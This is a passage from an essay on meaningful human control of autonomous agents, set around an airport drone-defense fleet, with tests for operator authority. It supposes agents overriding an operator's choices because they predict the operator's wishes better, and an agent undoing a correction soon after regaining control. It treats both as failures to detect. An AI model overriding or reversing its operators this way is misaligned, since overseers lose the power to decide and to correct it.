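The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, takes a stronger position in favor of pilot authority. Its *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* argues that in normal operation pilots should have "full and sole authority" to choose the level of automation. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both leave the final decision to the pilot, provided the pilot is able to make it.

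The designer of an airport's drone defense could copy this by adding a guard that stops two defending drones from colliding when the operator's waypoints put them on crossing paths. An agent that could veto the operator's choice of target would be much harder to justify, because the agent's aim might differ from the operator's.

### Being right and having the right to decide

Milli and colleagues illustrate obedience with two people who take over a self-driving car. The car should defer to its owner, who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The child would probably drive badly, but would have no right to drive the car even if they drove very well. An owner who drives slightly worse than the car still has the right to take the wheel.

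The mathematics covers only how well a robot serves someone's preferences. Suppose an agent could predict what an operator would want on reflection 95 times in 100, while the operator's hurried orders matched what they would want 90 times. Letting the agent override the operator might give the operator more of what they want, but the operator would no longer have the power to make the final decision. That loss hardly matters when the decision is how to turn around a tree, but it matters more when the decision puts people in a car park at risk and someone should be accountable to them.

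The operator's right to decide also has limits, because it comes from the airport and the law. It doesn't extend to sending the drones at a passenger jet. Tracking allows for this, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant reasons may include those of designers or legislators as well as the operator's. A fleet that refused an unlawful order could therefore be under meaningful human control, if people had set that limit and someone answered for it. Because humans can disagree, a rule that people should decide in advance whose decision prevails is more defensible than a rule that the human should always prevail.

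Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is guilty.

### Full human control can be nominal too

Steering everything by hand does not remove the problem of silence, even though no agent acts when the operator does nothing, because one person can make only so many decisions. Suppose each of the five drones needs a new decision every 10 seconds, and each decision takes the operator 4 seconds. The fleet needs 20 seconds of attention in every 10, so the operator can make only half of the decisions. When the operator misses one, the drone carries on towards an old waypoint that nobody would choose now.

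With human correction, agents would make the routine decisions, and the operator could spend the same 10 seconds on the two decisions that mattered most. If authority means the ability to bring about what one decides, correction may give the operator more of it.

Full control still has advantages. The operator gave every drone its last order and so knows what each was supposed to be doing, while an operator who watches agents may not. When things go wrong because one person had to steer five drones, investigators can trace the failure fairly clearly to whoever assigned them, and the remedy is to hire more operators. A person who steers one drone by hand, with good information and enough time, probably has more authority over it than any form of correction could give.

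### How to tell whether the human has authority

Researchers can test for authority without settling the philosophy. The most direct test of tracking is to change a reason that only the human knows. Researchers could run the same attacks twice from the same starting positions, telling the operator in only one version that the approaching drone is a patrol. If the fleet holds back in 80 of 100 attacks when the operator knows this and in 10 of 100 when they don't, the operator's knowledge made a large difference. If the two numbers are close, the fleet isn't responding to the operator's reasons, however well the override works.

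To find out whether an operator who doesn't intervene approves of what the drones are doing, researchers could freeze the simulation at random moments between interventions, hide the map, and ask what each drone is doing and whether the operator is content with it. An operator who knows what only two of the five drones are doing has not approved of the other three drones' actions.

A test of whether operators can intervene in time should use realistic radio delays and no pause button. For every interception, the log should show when the operator could first have seen the problem and when it became too late to stop the drone. If the time between the two is usually shorter than people need to respond, the agent is making those decisions alone. The log should also show how long each correction stayed in effect, since an agent can undo it soon after regaining control.

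To test for tracing, the organisation could name the person responsible before the fleet goes into use. That person would watch the start of ten recorded attacks, some with decoys, and predict what the agents do next. If they predict badly, they don't understand the system well enough to answer for it. If the engineers predict well but say someone else is responsible, the organisation has found the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

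The last test is whether the organisation punishes operators for overrides that prove needless. Elish notes that power relations at Three Mile Island may have kept worried operators from acting. An investigator could look up what happened to the last operator who called off the drones and turned out to be wrong. If needless overrides lead to reprimands, operators will learn to leave the agents alone, and the override logs will look the same as those of a fleet that never needed correcting.
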